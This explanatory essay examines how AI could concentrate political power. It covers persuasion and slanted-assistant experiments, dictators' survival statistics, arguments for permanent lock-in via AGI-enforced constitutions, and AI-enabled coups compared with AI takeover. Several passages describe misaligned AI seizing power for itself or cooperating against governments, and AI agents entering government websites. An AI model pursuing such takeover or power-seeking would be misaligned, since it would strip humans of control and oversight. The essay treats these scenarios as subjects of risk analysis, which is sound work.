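Signing a petition is also much safer in Britain than in many other places. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government obtained the names of several million Venezuelans who had signed a petition for a vote to remove him, and gave officials a simple program for looking them up. According to research that Xu cites, the signers' earnings fell by about 5%. It is harder to persuade people to sign if they expect to lose money or their job.

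### Paid volunteers and public debate

All these researchers recruited volunteers and paid most of them for their attention. Conversations in the contest with the debaters averaged 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long arguing about housing policy with a campaign's chatbot. People who avoid such experiments may also be harder to persuade. Lin's participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds, and it isn't clear whether that made them more stubborn or more obliging.

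If one voter in 20 had a conversation that still moved their opinion by 1.9 points several months later, average opinion would move by about 0.1 points, which could decide only the closest elections. Rival parties would also have AI, and people would hear from friends, journalists and relatives. The experiments measured the effect of one side's arguments without letting the other side answer.

A ruler who controlled the media could make real life more like the experiment. He or she might ban rival AI assistants and require everyone to use the official one for school, work and taxes. People would talk to it every day for years, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

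Distrust would be a particular obstacle to persuasion. Soviet citizens joked that there was no news in *Pravda* ("Truth") and no truth in *Izvestia* ("News"), their two main newspapers. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that when Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, it persuaded them less if the researchers had first warned them that it was biased against their party.

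But a ruler doesn't need to convince everyone. In Xu's theory, protests become dangerous when committed opponents attract moderate ones. Surveillance could help the ruler find and remove the committed opponents, while persuasion could keep moderates from joining protests at a lower cost than providing hospitals and pensions. Controlling information would also help, because people who privately dislike a government are much less likely to protest if they think they are alone.

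### Slanted assistants

People are on their guard when they know someone wants to persuade them, but they may be less careful with an assistant that helps them write a letter or explains a new law. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one answer. Those who had it argued for that answer more often, and a survey afterwards found that their own opinions had moved towards it. *Beyond Western Politics* (2025) describes an experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which people who used a politically biased model also adopted opinions and made decisions that matched the model's.

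These effects give power to whoever builds the assistant. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, even if every party had equal access to the best AI, its makers could still decide which positions it argued for. Users would be poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up.

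Outsiders can quickly spot a crude slant in a chatbot's answers. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. Users noticed within hours, and the company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions.

A subtler slant is harder to find. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users who differed only in their stated politics, and asked about subjects such as abortion and climate change. Claude mostly refused to engage, though it engaged more with conservatives, and it didn't adjust its views to theirs. Grok accommodated conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers. Each assistant's behaviour could change from one version to the next. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that a model's average leaning can differ from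 its leaning on a particular topic. Auditors therefore have to test many topics while posing as many kinds of user, and repeat the tests after each update. They can do this only if the company lets them and the government doesn't punish them for publishing the results.

### AI that helps citizens

The same abilities could make governments easier to challenge. In 2016 Brazilian volunteers built Rosie, a program that searches the expense claims of members of Congress for suspicious payments and posts them online. Current AI models could do the same with budgets, contracts and court records, which few citizens have time to read. A campaign group with no money for lawyers or translators could get much of the same help from these models almost free.

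AI can also help people decide how to vote. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* explains that models can gather information on request, adjust it to what the voter already knows and answer follow-up questions in dozens of languages. It also warns that they can state falsehoods confidently and have political biases. In an earlier experiment, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave people in divisive online conversations an assistant that suggested ways to rephrase their messages. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents speak. The experiment shows that AI can improve political conversations without changing participants' views on policy.

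Whether these benefits outweigh the dangers depends heavily on who controls the assistant. An assistant controlled by its user can read a government's budget critically, while one controlled by the government can leave out embarrassing details and report who asked. A state can also control an assistant it doesn't own by threatening the company that runs it.

Competition between AI companies makes this kind of control much harder. Someone who suspects one assistant can put the same question to another, and a company that hides a scandal risks losing customers to a competitor that doesn't. Competition gives less protection if all the companies fear the same government, or if customers prefer an assistant that agrees with them. Competition between surveillance suppliers may only give the police cheaper and better cameras. Citizens can also use AI to watch officials, but unlike the police, they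 have no power to arrest the people they watch.

In democracies, then, the evidence gives more reason to worry about a gradual slant in what people read than about AI persuading a whole country to obey. The danger is greater where the government already controls the police, the courts and the media. Replacing human watchers and propagandists with AI there would remove people who might have changed sides, and peaceful movements were already succeeding less often even when governments still needed those people.

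Open-weight models can help people partly get around a censored assistant. The Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. But DeepSeek published the parameters of its R1 model, and in February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version it had retrained to answer questions about such topics. The retrained version runs without an internet connection, but someone in China would first have to download it without the police noticing.

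## Could concentrated power become permanent?

Surveillance and propaganda have kept many rulers in power for decades, but no ruler has stayed in power permanently. Lock-in means a state of affairs that, once reached, is very unlikely to change for a very long time. People who fear that power could become locked in argue that technology might remove the causes that have ended dictatorships so far. Survivors could rebuild if a world dictatorship collapsed after twenty years, but several hundred generations would live under one that lasted ten thousand years.

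### How dictators lose power

The political scientist Milan Svolik classified 303 dictators who lost office after the Second World War in ways their constitutions did not provide for:

| How they lost power | Dictators | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coup by insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

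In Svolik's theory, insiders can restrain a dictator only while they can credibly threaten to remove him. That threat fades if he survives his first years and gets rid of his strongest rivals. It could fade faster if loyal machines replaced his guards, spies and soldiers. But he would still need people or AI systems to maintain the machines, and an engineer who gained control of the machines' instructions might bring over the whole army at once, whereas a rebel colonel can usually bring over only his own regiment.

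Removing a dictator often leaves the dictatorship in place. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) followed 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. It counts a regime as continuing as long as its leaders come from the same group under the same basic rules. About 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. When Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, another officer from his inner circle, replaced him and ruled for almost thirty years.

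A regime usually survives its dictator's natural death. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *When Dictators Die*, studied all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in power a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%, according to their summary in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016). After other kinds of exit, the figures were 43% and 32%. This makes sense because most people around a dying dictator chose to support him and could lose their privileges if they fought over the succession. Regimes without a strong party or military were more fragile, but only 22% of them collapsed when the leader died.

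If rulers stopped ageing, regimes would not have to manage successions. The economist Bryan Caplan told 80,000 Hours in 2018 that if Stalin had found a way to live forever, there was an 80% chance he would still be ruling Russia. That implies he would have had only about a 0.3% chance of losing power each year. Monarchs, the most secure autocrats in the data of Geddes and colleagues, lost power at a rate of about 5% a year, not counting natural deaths and foreign invasions.

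The researcher Anders Sandberg disagreed with Caplan. According to a comment in *Forever Leaders*, an online discussion, Sandberg's data suggest that dictators who didn't age would rule for only about four more years on average, because most lose power before they grow old. But a few might still rule for centuries. In Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), Frantz explains that once a personalist dictator, one who dominates his party and army, has ruled for 20 years, he is more likely to leave office by dying than in any other way. Life extension would therefore help the most entrenched rulers most.

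Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that since the end of the Cold War, popular revolts have caused a growing share of dictators' exits, while coups have caused a smaller share. Automated police could make revolts much harder to win. In the longer run, rulers might not need police. If most of a future population were AI systems, or if parents or the state could choose children's preferences, a ruler could fill the world with beings who sincerely supported him.

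Foreign armies have removed few dictators, but they overthrew the Nazi and Khmer Rouge regimes. A single world power would have no foreign enemies on Earth that could overthrow it.

### How the yearly risk adds up

If a regime has the same chance p of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. A regime with a 95% chance of surviving each year has only a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. The table shows how quickly the chance of lasting rises as p falls. The figures for military regimes and monarchies come from Geddes and colleagues.

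| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 20 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (military regimes) | 6% | 1 in a million | Practically none |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | Practically none |
| 2% (monarchies) | 67% | 13% | 1 in 600 million |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.98% | 99.9% | 99% |

To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a yearly risk of collapse of about 0.07%, roughly a thirtieth of the rate for monarchies. Removing one cause of collapse would not be enough. If technology ended all coups but left a 1% yearly risk from everything else, the regime would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century.

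Nobody knows p, the yearly chance that a regime run with advanced AI would fall, and this uncertainty makes very long rule more likely than a single best guess would suggest. Suppose there is a 90% chance that p is 5% and a 10% chance that it is 0.1%. The regime then has almost a 10% chance of lasting a century, nearly all of it from the case where p is 0.1%. Someone who thinks lasting rule is improbable can therefore still have good reason to worry about it.

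### Caplan's totalitarian threat

Caplan set out his argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter about governments that try to control almost every part of their people's lives, in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In extracts published by Econlib (2005), Caplan writes that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they didn't last very long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before foreign armies destroyed it. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao.

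These last two cases are consistent with the finding that regimes usually survive a leader's death. The Chinese Communist Party still rules, but it abandoned most of Mao's policies. Caplan argues that totalitarianism is hard to pass on because a ruler can't tell which ambitious deputies believe in the cause and which are pretending, so a reformer may eventually reach the top. Better knowledge of genes and brains could help a regime screen out doubters, and life extension would remove the need to choose a successor.

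Caplan also thinks that free countries weaken totalitarian ones by example. In 1989 Boris Yeltsin, still a member of the Communist Party, visited an ordinary supermarket in Houston and was shocked by how much it stocked. Under a world government, no official could make such a visit, and the rulers could blame poverty on nature.

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more (Econlib, 2008). He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not decrease and 25% if only one country remained. He admits that these numbers involve guesswork, but the 250-fold difference shows how much his argument depends on rival countries disappearing. He therefore warns that a world government created to prevent other catastrophes could do more harm than good.

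### How AI could preserve a ruler's goals

"AGI and Lock-in" (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers what could happen if power were held by artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of an ageing ruler. AGI is AI that can do every kind of intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper argues that people could store a very detailed description of values without losing any of it, and could build AGI-run institutions that faithfully pursued those values. It also argues that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years, perhaps even trillions.

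The claim about storage is the easiest to defend, because computers can correct errors by comparing copies. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, and a computer checks the copies every year and resets any that disagree with the majority. With three copies, the chance of an uncorrected error in a given year is about 0.03%. With 21 copies, it is about 1 in 30 million billion. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so they would have to be far enough apart that no single fire or saboteur could reach them all.

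The second claim is that AI could also enforce the stored goals. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a dominant power might do this for a constitution:

1. Its engineers train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the AGI's goal.
2. They build all police and military AI to obey the constitution, to settle doubtful cases by asking the AGI, and to stop anyone from building forces that aren't loyal.
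3. They keep copies of the AGI in many places.
4. As the working systems learn and change, the engineers (or other AI systems) reload the original AGI to check that the newer ones still have the same goals.

The second and fourth steps would require far more reliable alignment than anyone has achieved. The paper's third claim also assumes that most powerful actors have already agreed or that one group has already won. The paper therefore gives good reasons to think lock-in is physically possible, but little evidence about how likely anyone is to achieve it.

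The same methods could also enforce a constitution that guarantees elections, or a peace treaty between two countries. But a mistake in either document would be as hard to correct as a dictator's decree.

### From temporary power to lasting control

MacAskill defends a weaker claim, which he calls persistent path-dependence. An event has this property if it could easily have gone differently, its effects last for much of civilisation's future, and those effects make that future predictably better or worse. This does not require the same government to stay in power. For instance, if the United States or China came to dominate the world, its political system might later change a great deal, but the future could still depend on which country had won.

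He also argues that a group could start with temporary power and extend it, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government that would very probably last ten years could use that time to secure itself for the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. If each stage has a 90% chance of success, the government has a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, which together last more than 10,000 years. A regime with the same chance of surviving its first ten years but a constant yearly risk would have almost no chance of lasting a thousand. Even so, the chance of having survived every stage shrinks as the stages add up, so the government could be permanent only if the risk per stage fell quickly enough.

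History gives some support to the first part of this argument, because rulers have very often used their power to get more. MacAskill mentions the Albigensian Crusade, which began in 1209 and killed about 200,000 Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. By 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Longer lives would strengthen the motive, since rulers could expect to enjoy the benefits themselves. Fast technological change would also give them an excuse. Forethought expects some of the measures that protect rulers, such as mass surveillance, to also help prevent attacks with biological weapons.

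But there is no historical example of the later stages. Rulers who entrenched themselves for ten years did not usually become twice as secure over the next twenty. The argument depends on technology continuing to eliminate threats to a ruler's power faster than opponents create new ones.

### Claims in space

Almost everything a future civilisation could own is in space. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that a country that captured much of the rest could outgrow all others without fighting a war. A brief technological lead could then become permanent.

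The next step would be other stars. MacAskill thinks the energy needed to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies as well, equals only minutes or hours of the Sun's output. Each spacecraft would carry an AGI and tiny robots that could build an industrial base from local materials. If the rule were "finders keepers", the group that was strongest when the launches began might own nearly everything forever. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. (The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory in space, but it doesn't clearly say who owns what a company extracts there.)

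Owners would keep these star systems only if defence were much easier than attack, which is far from certain. The distances favour defenders, who would have years to prepare and a star's energy to use. But a one-kilogram object moving at 90% of the speed of light carries as much energy as 28 million tonnes of TNT, and a planet can't be moved out of its way. Capturing a system would be harder than destroying it, because the attacker's ships would have to slow down and then fight defenders with an established industry.

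Even if defence were easier than attack, a single ruler would not clearly benefit. A ruler on Earth who sent an order to the nearest star system would wait more than eight years for a reply, and if a colony there rebelled, its defensive advantage would protect it from Earth too. Settling space could therefore make the first division of power permanent, but a group trying to rule everywhere would depend on its distant machines staying loyal. If many groups each held some power from the start, strong defences could keep power spread out.

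### What could still bring such a regime down?

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that a regime seeking lasting rule would first have to dominate much of the world, through conquest or by taking over a great power or a world government. That is very hard, but it has to happen only once, so the difficulty would only delay lasting rule. The regime would then have to keep out rivals, suppress resistance and prevent social change for as long as it wanted to last, and these obstacles would threaten its rule every year.

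Rulers might change their minds. Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in 1985 intending to strengthen communism, and within seven years his reforms had helped end it. A ruler who lived for a thousand years would have many more chances to grow bored, change religion or develop a conscience. This would be a lasting risk to the regime, although most changes of mind would leave the ruler in charge. MacAskill adds that a dictator would never have to hear an opposing view, and that people may one day be able to fix their own beliefs permanently. A ruler who did that, or handed control to an AGI with fixed goals, would remove the risk. Many rulers might refuse because they would be giving up their freedom to decide.

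AI copies might drift from their original goals as they learned. If engineers could eventually check the copies reliably against the original, drift would only delay lock-in. Deciding how to interpret the regime's laws is a harder problem. MacAskill likens reloading the original AGI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the American constitution. But within four years of its drafting, Madison and Hamilton disagreed about whether it allowed a national bank. A single AGI could settle every dispute, even if some of its answers were arbitrary. The laws might then change in ways their designers never wanted, while the regime stayed just as firmly in power.

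A ruling group could split into factions for as long as several people shared power. MacAskill suggests that a regime in which every official and soldier is a copy of Stalin could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. That seems doubtful, because the real Stalin wanted power for himself. By Nikita Khrushchev's count, 98 of the 139 people elected to the party's Central Committee in 1934 were later arrested and shot, most of them within four years. Thousands of Stalins might each want to be in charge. This objection is much weaker against copies of an AGI with a single impersonal goal, such as enforcing a constitution, because they would have less to fight over.

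Unforeseen shocks are the best reason to doubt that any regime could last for millions of years. In the 1520s a disease, probably smallpox, killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and set off a war between two of his sons, which helped a few hundred Spaniards conquer the empire. The Incas could not have planned for people they didn't know existed. Forethought argues that such surprises would become rarer as AI predicted disasters and inventors ran out of important things to invent. But even a 1 in 10,000 risk each year of a shock that ended the regime would leave it almost no chance of lasting a million years. The regime would still have about a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, which is little comfort to the people who would have to live under it.

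Research on this question is thin. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". A contributor to the online discussion *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* also complains that few people have studied the subject carefully.

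Failed forecasts are another reason to doubt confident claims. In 1979 the American political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick argued that history gave no grounds for expecting communist regimes to reform themselves into democracies. In January 1989 the East German leader Erich Honecker said that the Berlin Wall would still be standing in 50 or even 100 years if the reasons for it remained, but it opened that November. *How Tyrants Fall* points out that a dictator's long rule often hides how fragile his position is. The Assad family had ruled Syria for more than fifty years when rebels drove it out in less than two weeks in 2024.

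These failures show how badly outsiders, and even rulers, can misjudge a regime's yearly risk of collapse, though they don't change the risk itself. People have also overestimated it. When Kim Il Sung died in 1994, with North Korea close to famine, many foreign experts expected the regime to collapse within a few years, but thirty years later his grandson was in power.

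## Is this a catastrophic risk of its own, and how likely is it?

A world government as durable as North Korea's would be a disaster even if nobody died while it took power and every machine worked as intended. People who study catastrophic risks have known this for more than twenty years, but until recently few of them worked on it. They focused mostly on events that could kill everyone and, later, on AI that might disobey its makers.

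### How the idea entered the study of catastrophic risk

In 2002 Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. This definition includes futures in which people survive. He sorted these risks into four classes. In a bang, a sudden disaster kills everyone. In a crunch, people survive but never develop the most advanced technology. In a shriek, they develop it but achieve only a tiny part of what was possible and worth having. In a whimper, an advanced civilisation slowly loses what made it valuable.

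One of Bostrom's shrieks was a repressive world government. He suggested that a small group could create one if it controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals. This is close to the present worry, but in 2002 it was one of about twenty risks he listed. In 2013 he replaced the four classes with extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. A lasting world dictatorship with advanced technology would usually be a flawed realisation, in which humanity develops nearly all the technology it can but ends up in a bad state it can't escape.

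The philosopher Toby Ord discussed the idea at greater length in *The Precipice* (2020), which describes three kinds of unrecoverable dystopia. In the first, people all dislike their world but cannot coordinate to change it. In the second, a small group forces its preferred world on everyone else. In the third, most people want the world they have, although it is far worse than they realise. Extreme concentration of power most obviously leads to the second kind, but rulers who controlled what people believed could also produce the third. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one from unaligned AI at one in ten, but he gave no separate figure for dystopia.

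AI companies took up this worry early. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, told Elon Musk by email that the organisation existed partly to prevent a dictatorship based on AI, and that the control he wanted over it could make him the dictator. The emails became public in Musk's later lawsuit. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". According to *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a post on LessWrong, the Charter treats this danger as nearly as important as alignment. The Charter doesn't specify how much concentration would be undue or who would decide.

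### The 80,000 Hours profile

80,000 Hours published Rose Hadshar's profile of the problem in April 2025 and updated it that December. Another of its pages, *AI-enabled power grabs*, describes military leaders and politicians who use AI to take or keep control. The profile adds two causes of concentrated power. Economic change could make a few people rich enough to ignore existing institutions, and people could lose the ability to understand what was happening and organise against it. 80,000 Hours worries most about combinations of the three. For example, money buys political influence, and people who don't know that power is shifting won't try to stop it.

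The profile illustrates this with an invented American company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. The government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a secret council with nine seats, three of which go to Apex. By 2032 AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. The president wants to block a merger that would give one company 60% of the compute behind American AI, but the attempt fails after the council's economic models, which run on Apex's technology, predict collapse. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated, which on 2026 figures would raise the US share of world output from a quarter to about half. Executives at two companies can now steer every major decision, though there has been no coup.

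80,000 Hours presents this scenario as one stylised possibility among many. It requires a long series of failures within about six years, with no court, foreign government or competitor interrupting it. However, some of the failures make others more likely. For example, a government that depends on AI companies for revenue is less likely to block their mergers.

80,000 Hours ranks problems by scale, by how few people work on them and by how solvable they seem. It ranks AI takeover first but also gives extreme concentration of power its highest priority level. When it wrote its profile of the problem, it knew of a few dozen people working on it, not all of them full-time, and of only one public grant programme, worth $4 million. This neglect is a good reason to consider the problem when choosing a career, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. 80,000 Hours gives no probability, and it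 accepts that power might stay spread out by default, because those who now hold power will fight to keep it. It also advises most readers to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly, since clumsy efforts could backfire.

### Whose values would aligned AI serve?

Preserving human values after superintelligence arrives requires that humanity survives, that the machines do what their controllers want (alignment), and that control of them does not end up with a very small group that nobody can check. If five people controlled perfectly obedient machines, the values of the other eight billion would count only as much as those five chose.

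*The value of moral diversity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that if power is concentrated, fewer value systems will probably shape the future. This would prevent moral trade, in which people with different values make deals that each side considers an improvement. Suppose one group cares mostly about keeping Earth wild and another mostly about settling space. Each gives its main cause 90 points out of 100 and the other cause 10. If they split Earth and space evenly, each group gets 50 points. If the first group decides about Earth and the second about space, each gets 90. But a ruler who shared the first group's values could decide about both, getting all 100 points and leaving the second group with none.

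Moral diversity also has drawbacks, as the post acknowledges. The more people share power, the more likely it is that at least one of them has cruel values. Trade can also go badly if someone gains by threatening to do what others hate most. The third condition is therefore a reason not to let very few people decide, but it doesn't show that every value system deserves equal influence.

AI might protect everyone's interests even when its operators object. The LessWrong map of the problem lists whether AI could do this as an important open question. If it could, it would be much less useful to a dictator. But somebody would have to decide what everyone's interests are and train the AI to respect them, so its designers would still have a great deal of power.

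### How it differs from other dangers

Extreme concentration of power shares causes with several other dangers, but the outcomes and remedies differ.

| Danger | Who ends up in control | What goes wrong | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme concentration of power | A very small group of people | AI obeys people whom nobody can check | Limits on what any one person can order AI to do, wider access to AI |
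| AI takeover | AI systems | AI pursues its own goals | Alignment, tests for hidden goals, tight limits on what AI can do |
| Misuse by many small actors | Nobody new | Criminals or terrorists get dangerous abilities | Restricted access, better defences |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI systems, a few owners or nobody | Institutions stop needing people | Keeping people in roles that give them influence |
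| Ordinary inequality | Many rich people and companies, within the law | Some people have far more than others | Taxes, welfare, competition law |

The most similar risk is AI takeover. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare the two in a post about their work on AI-enabled coups. In both, people develop superhuman AI that then seizes power, but in a coup it does so for a small group that controls it, while in a takeover it is misaligned and does so for itself. They consider AI-enabled coups comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. They also suggest that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or in whichever country led in AI.

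Misaligned AI and extreme concentration of human power need different remedies because solving the first can make the second worse. Cotra imagines a future in which AI runs both the American and the Chinese armed forces. If both systems were misaligned, they might cooperate to remove both governments. Reliable alignment would prevent that, but it would also give each president an army that obeyed every order.

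Misuse of AI by many small actors is nearly the opposite of concentrated power. A criminal who uses AI to shut down a hospital's computers may do terrible harm, but doesn't gain the power to govern anyone. The usual remedy is to limit the most dangerous abilities to a few people or organizations, which helps to concentrate power.

Gradual disempowerment can, but need not, end in extreme concentration of power. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* distinguishes concentration from a shift of power, in which many actors still share power but none of them is human. Breaking up the largest AI companies might prevent concentration but would do little to prevent such a shift. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a permanent loss of human influence would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody set out to gain power. If so, a future in which ten people kept all the influence would seem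 to be a catastrophe too.

Stead and Hobbs note that AI can concentrate power in many ways that aren't extreme risks. Inequality becomes an extreme risk only once the richest people can overrule the government.

Some people find the distinction between human and AI takeover unhelpful, and *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post announcing the profile, reports two of their reasons. They think most takeovers would involve both humans and AI systems seeking power, so nobody could tell at the time which kind was happening. They also think the distinction would hardly matter once people could tell, because most of the future's value would be lost either way.

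The first complaint is probably right. If a president postponed an election on the advice of an AI that had its own plans, he might not know which of them was using the other. But people can act on the distinction before anything happens. Some can test whether a model obeys its operators, while others draft a law limiting what operators may order it to do. The law is still necessary if the model is obedient. Some work can help with both dangers. 80,000 Hours gives the example of audits that check a model's goals, which make tampering harder for both humans and AI systems.

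### Would a human takeover be worse than an AI takeover?

The second complaint assumes that the two outcomes are about equally bad, but Tom Davidson and colleagues say that one person taking over the world might be even worse than an AI takeover. Davidson had made the case in rough notes in January 2025. He argued that people often fall far short of their own moral standards, while the AI models of the time were already more patient, honest and selfless than most people. He also argued that evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers can choose what to reward when they train an AI.

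This comparison is between a typical AI and a typical person, and neither is likely to take over the world. A person who did would probably be more ruthless than most. But an AI that seized power would have shown that its training had failed, so its earlier good behavior would be little evidence of its real goals. Knowing that a takeover has happened should lower our opinion of whoever carried it out, and it isn't obvious whether it should fall further for a human or an AI.

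People who would prefer a human ruler to an AI can point to what humans have in common. Even a selfish dictator probably enjoys company, music and good food, and loves somebody. He might share some of his wealth once he had more than he could use, or become kinder after centuries of thought. An AI might pursue a goal that no person values, and kill everyone for the land and energy it needed.

On the other hand, humans sometimes hurt people on purpose. A vengeful ruler might keep his enemies alive to punish them, whereas an indifferent AI would have no reason to. The answer therefore depends heavily on how likely extreme cruelty is and how bad we think it is compared with extinction. For illustration, suppose the best future is worth 100 points, extinction 0 and a world of mass torture −100. Suppose also that an AI takeover has a 95% chance of causing extinction and a 5% chance of leading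 to a future worth 50 points, and that a human ruler produces either a mediocre future worth 20 points or mass torture.

| Who takes over | Chance of mass torture | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0% | 2.5 |
| Human | 10% | 8 |
| Human | 20% | −4 |

The human ruler is the better prospect if the chance of torture is 10%, but the AI is better if the chance is 20%. Nobody can estimate this chance well enough to decide between them, and an AI that had learned from human writing might not be indifferent to people. Davidson's argument is a good reason not to assume that a human ruler would be the safe option, but it doesn't establish that one would be worse than an AI.

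### Does it have to be permanent?

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, set a demanding test for calling anything an existential catastrophe. They examine how AI could cause extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment, and require separate evidence for each step. Disempowerment becomes existential only if people lose both meaningful influence over the long-term future and every realistic way of regaining it. Handing important decisions to AI isn't enough, because people may still be able to take them back, and even a low chance of recovery doesn't prove that recovery is impossible.

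By this standard, concentration of power alone doesn't establish an existential catastrophe, so anyone who claims it would be one has to defend several estimates. Suppose there is a 20% chance that power becomes extremely concentrated, a 25% chance that it then stays that way permanently, and an 80% chance that permanent rule by a small group would waste most of humanity's potential. The chance of an existential catastrophe is then 4% (20% × 25% × 80%), and quoting the 20% as the existential risk would overstate it fivefold.

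The definition also has a gap when some humans keep power and others lose it. Sienicki and Sienicki imagine rating human influence from 0 to 1, but leave open how to account for its distribution among people. If ten people controlled everything, one could say that humans were still fully in charge, or that more than eight billion of them had no influence at all. Most people would surely not be reassured by the first description. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that accounting for distribution involves a moral judgment about whose interests count.

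A catastrophe doesn't have to be existential, however. The Chinese famine of 1958–61 was a catastrophe even though China later recovered. Permanence matters a great deal to people mainly concerned with the very long-term future, but everyone else has reason to fear such a regime even if it is sure to fall.

### Is the problem already here?

Some critics think talk of future dictators distracts from the power companies already have. International Policy Digest argues that the greatest threat AI poses to democracy is the centralisation of power for corporate gain, rather than disinformation or biased software. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) objects that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent while claiming to respect democracy.

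O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, distrusts the forecasts themselves, arguing that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. If the public believes this, it has a reason to give those leaders more power. OpenAI's history lends the argument some support, because the company promised to prevent undue concentration of power and then became one of the world's largest users of compute.

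*The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes how weak public oversight can be. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. The commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives their reports or can punish them. Days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its AI agents got into the websites of the US Department of Commerce and the SEC, the financial regulator, around the middle of the year. Görgen adds that governments in the Global South could only watch.

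This is a good example of power with little accountability, but not of extreme concentration of power. Congress could replace the commitment with a law, a new president could abandon it, and the companies that signed it compete with one another. The critics are right that people don't need to believe in superintelligence to want public audits of AI companies. They are also right to be wary when a company warns about AI and then concludes that it should be the first to build it.

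But the critics' argument doesn't show that the future danger is unreal. If a few companies already escape public control while they need thousands of employees and millions of customers, we should worry more that they might one day need far fewer. Still, people who focus on one danger may neglect the other. Someone thinking about a world dictatorship in 2040 may overlook a worker who loses her job to software this year and has nobody to appeal to. If we look only at today's abuses, we may settle for a fine that a company could easily pay once it became much richer.

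### What 272 experts thought

The largest study to quantify this danger is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), who recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. Between September and November 2025, 214 of the experts completed all three rounds. The experts considered 24 risks from AI, but rated the severity only of those in their own areas of expertise.

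For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the five years to late 2030, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). On average, the panel gave power centralisation a severity of 3.47 and an 18% chance of catastrophic harm. For example, an expert who gave the levels 5, 10, 35, 32 and 18 points, in that order, would be very close to the panel's average, with a severity of 3.48 and an 18% chance of catastrophe.

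These figures assume that governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI's risks. The experts also gave figures for a scenario with practical, cost-effective safeguards.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
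| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
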